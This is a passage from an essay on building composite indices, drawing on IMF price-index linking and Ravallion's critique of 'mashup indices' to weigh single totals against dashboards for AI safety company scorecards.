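Price statisticians use ratios to join an old index to a new one. Their task is much easier because prices have a true zero, people care about percentage changes, and household spending supplies the weights. In one of the IMF's examples, the old index stands at 119.88 in the month when the new one starts at 100, so statisticians multiply later values of the new index by about 1.199 to continue the old series. The result still depends on the shared period they choose. In another example, joining the series in December 2017 gives annual inflation of 3.5% for January 2018, while joining them on the 2017 average gives 3.2%. The IMF prefers a full year because a single month may be unusual.

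New goods have no earlier prices on record, so statisticians use the price history of something similar. In the IMF's example, they use the past price changes of stewing beef for brisket, and the average change for all meat for corned beef. A scorecard that adds an indicator on AI agents could likewise use the trend of its older indicators on chatbots. But beef prices tend to move together, whereas companies may have learned to control chatbots without learning to control agents.

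Errors also accumulate along a chain of links. If each link has an independent error of about e points, n links have a total error of about e√n. With a two-point error per link, ten yearly revisions would give an error of about 6.3 points over a decade, and two revisions would give 2.8. Frequent small revisions keep an index current but make distant years harder to compare. Testing the latest models on a few old benchmarks, or scoring today's companies on the original list, gives a direct comparison that doesn't depend on the links in between.

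### One figure or a dashboard

Some critics would avoid much of this trouble by replacing the total with a dashboard that shows each indicator or subject separately. Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's development research group, used the term "mashup index" for a composite whose makers can choose the ingredients and weights freely, limited only by the available data. He contrasted such indices with gross domestic product, which uses market prices as weights and relies on economic theory to explain what those weights mean. Nearly all the AI scorecards are mashup indices by this definition.

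Ravallion mainly objects that a total score contains trade-offs its makers seldom examine. In any weighted sum, one point on indicator i offsets wᵢ/wⱼ points on indicator j. He calculated that the 2010 version of the Human Development Index valued an extra year of life at $0.50 of yearly income per person in Zimbabwe and at almost $9,000 in the richest countries. A Zimbabwean policy that added a year to life expectancy but cost each person 51 cents a year would have lowered the country's score. The team behind the index replied that it was never a complete measure of welfare, so these figures don't express anyone's values. Ravallion answers that these rates still determine how the score changes, whatever the team intended.

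The same test exposes odd trade-offs in AI scorecards, such as the one in SaferAI's weights between explaining an omitted risk and halting development.

The totals are also a poor guide to action. In Ravallion's example, some districts have low incomes but good public services, and others have high incomes but poor services. A government that ranked them all by one poverty score could send cash to a district that needs clinics, or the reverse. Similarly, a regulator deciding whether to inspect a company's security or its treatment of whistleblowers needs a separate score for each.

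Supporters of a single figure argue that it attracts attention, and that attention leads to action. Sharpe (2004), quoted by the OECD, says the "aggregators" believe that a total can capture something real and is extremely useful for interesting the media and hence policymakers. The OECD adds that composites are easier to interpret than a long list of indicators and can promote accountability. In July 2026 the AI Safety Index had 37 indicators for nine companies, or 333 separate judgements, and almost nobody would compare them one by one. Averaging can also cancel out some of the random error in individual indicators.

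Attention to an index doesn't always lead to useful action. A cabinet minister in a developing country told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to do something quickly about the country's low rank in Doing Business. The minister picked out the key indicators and improved the rank markedly with a few simple legal changes, which he readily admitted were unlikely to affect the country's development. The low rank did lead to reform, as defenders of a single figure say it does, but the minister reformed whatever was easiest to change.

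Ravallion would keep composite indices, but with clearer warnings, visible trade-offs and tests of other weights. He credits the Human Development Index with making people think about more than income, and praises the OECD's Better Life Index, whose website lets users set their own weights. When he counted only health in Newsweek's 2010 ranking of the world's best countries, Finland fell from first place to 17th. Readers who can change the weights themselves quickly learn how much a rank depends on the index makers' priorities.

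Dashboards have weaknesses too. Someone still has to choose the indicators, each indicator can drift, and journalists can calculate their own total. But a revision does less damage to a dashboard than to a composite. If the makers replace the questions on security, only the security scores stop being comparable with earlier editions, while in a composite the total does. Makers who want publicity could therefore publish half a dozen subject scores as the lasting record and calculate a total for each edition, without comparing totals across revisions.

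An index can use its lowest component score as the total instead of an average. Ravallion mentions a proposal by Segura and Moya to judge a country's human development this way, so that nothing can offset a serious failure. By that rule, Anthropic's overall grade in the December 2025 AI Safety Index would have been a D, its grade for existential safety, instead of a C+.
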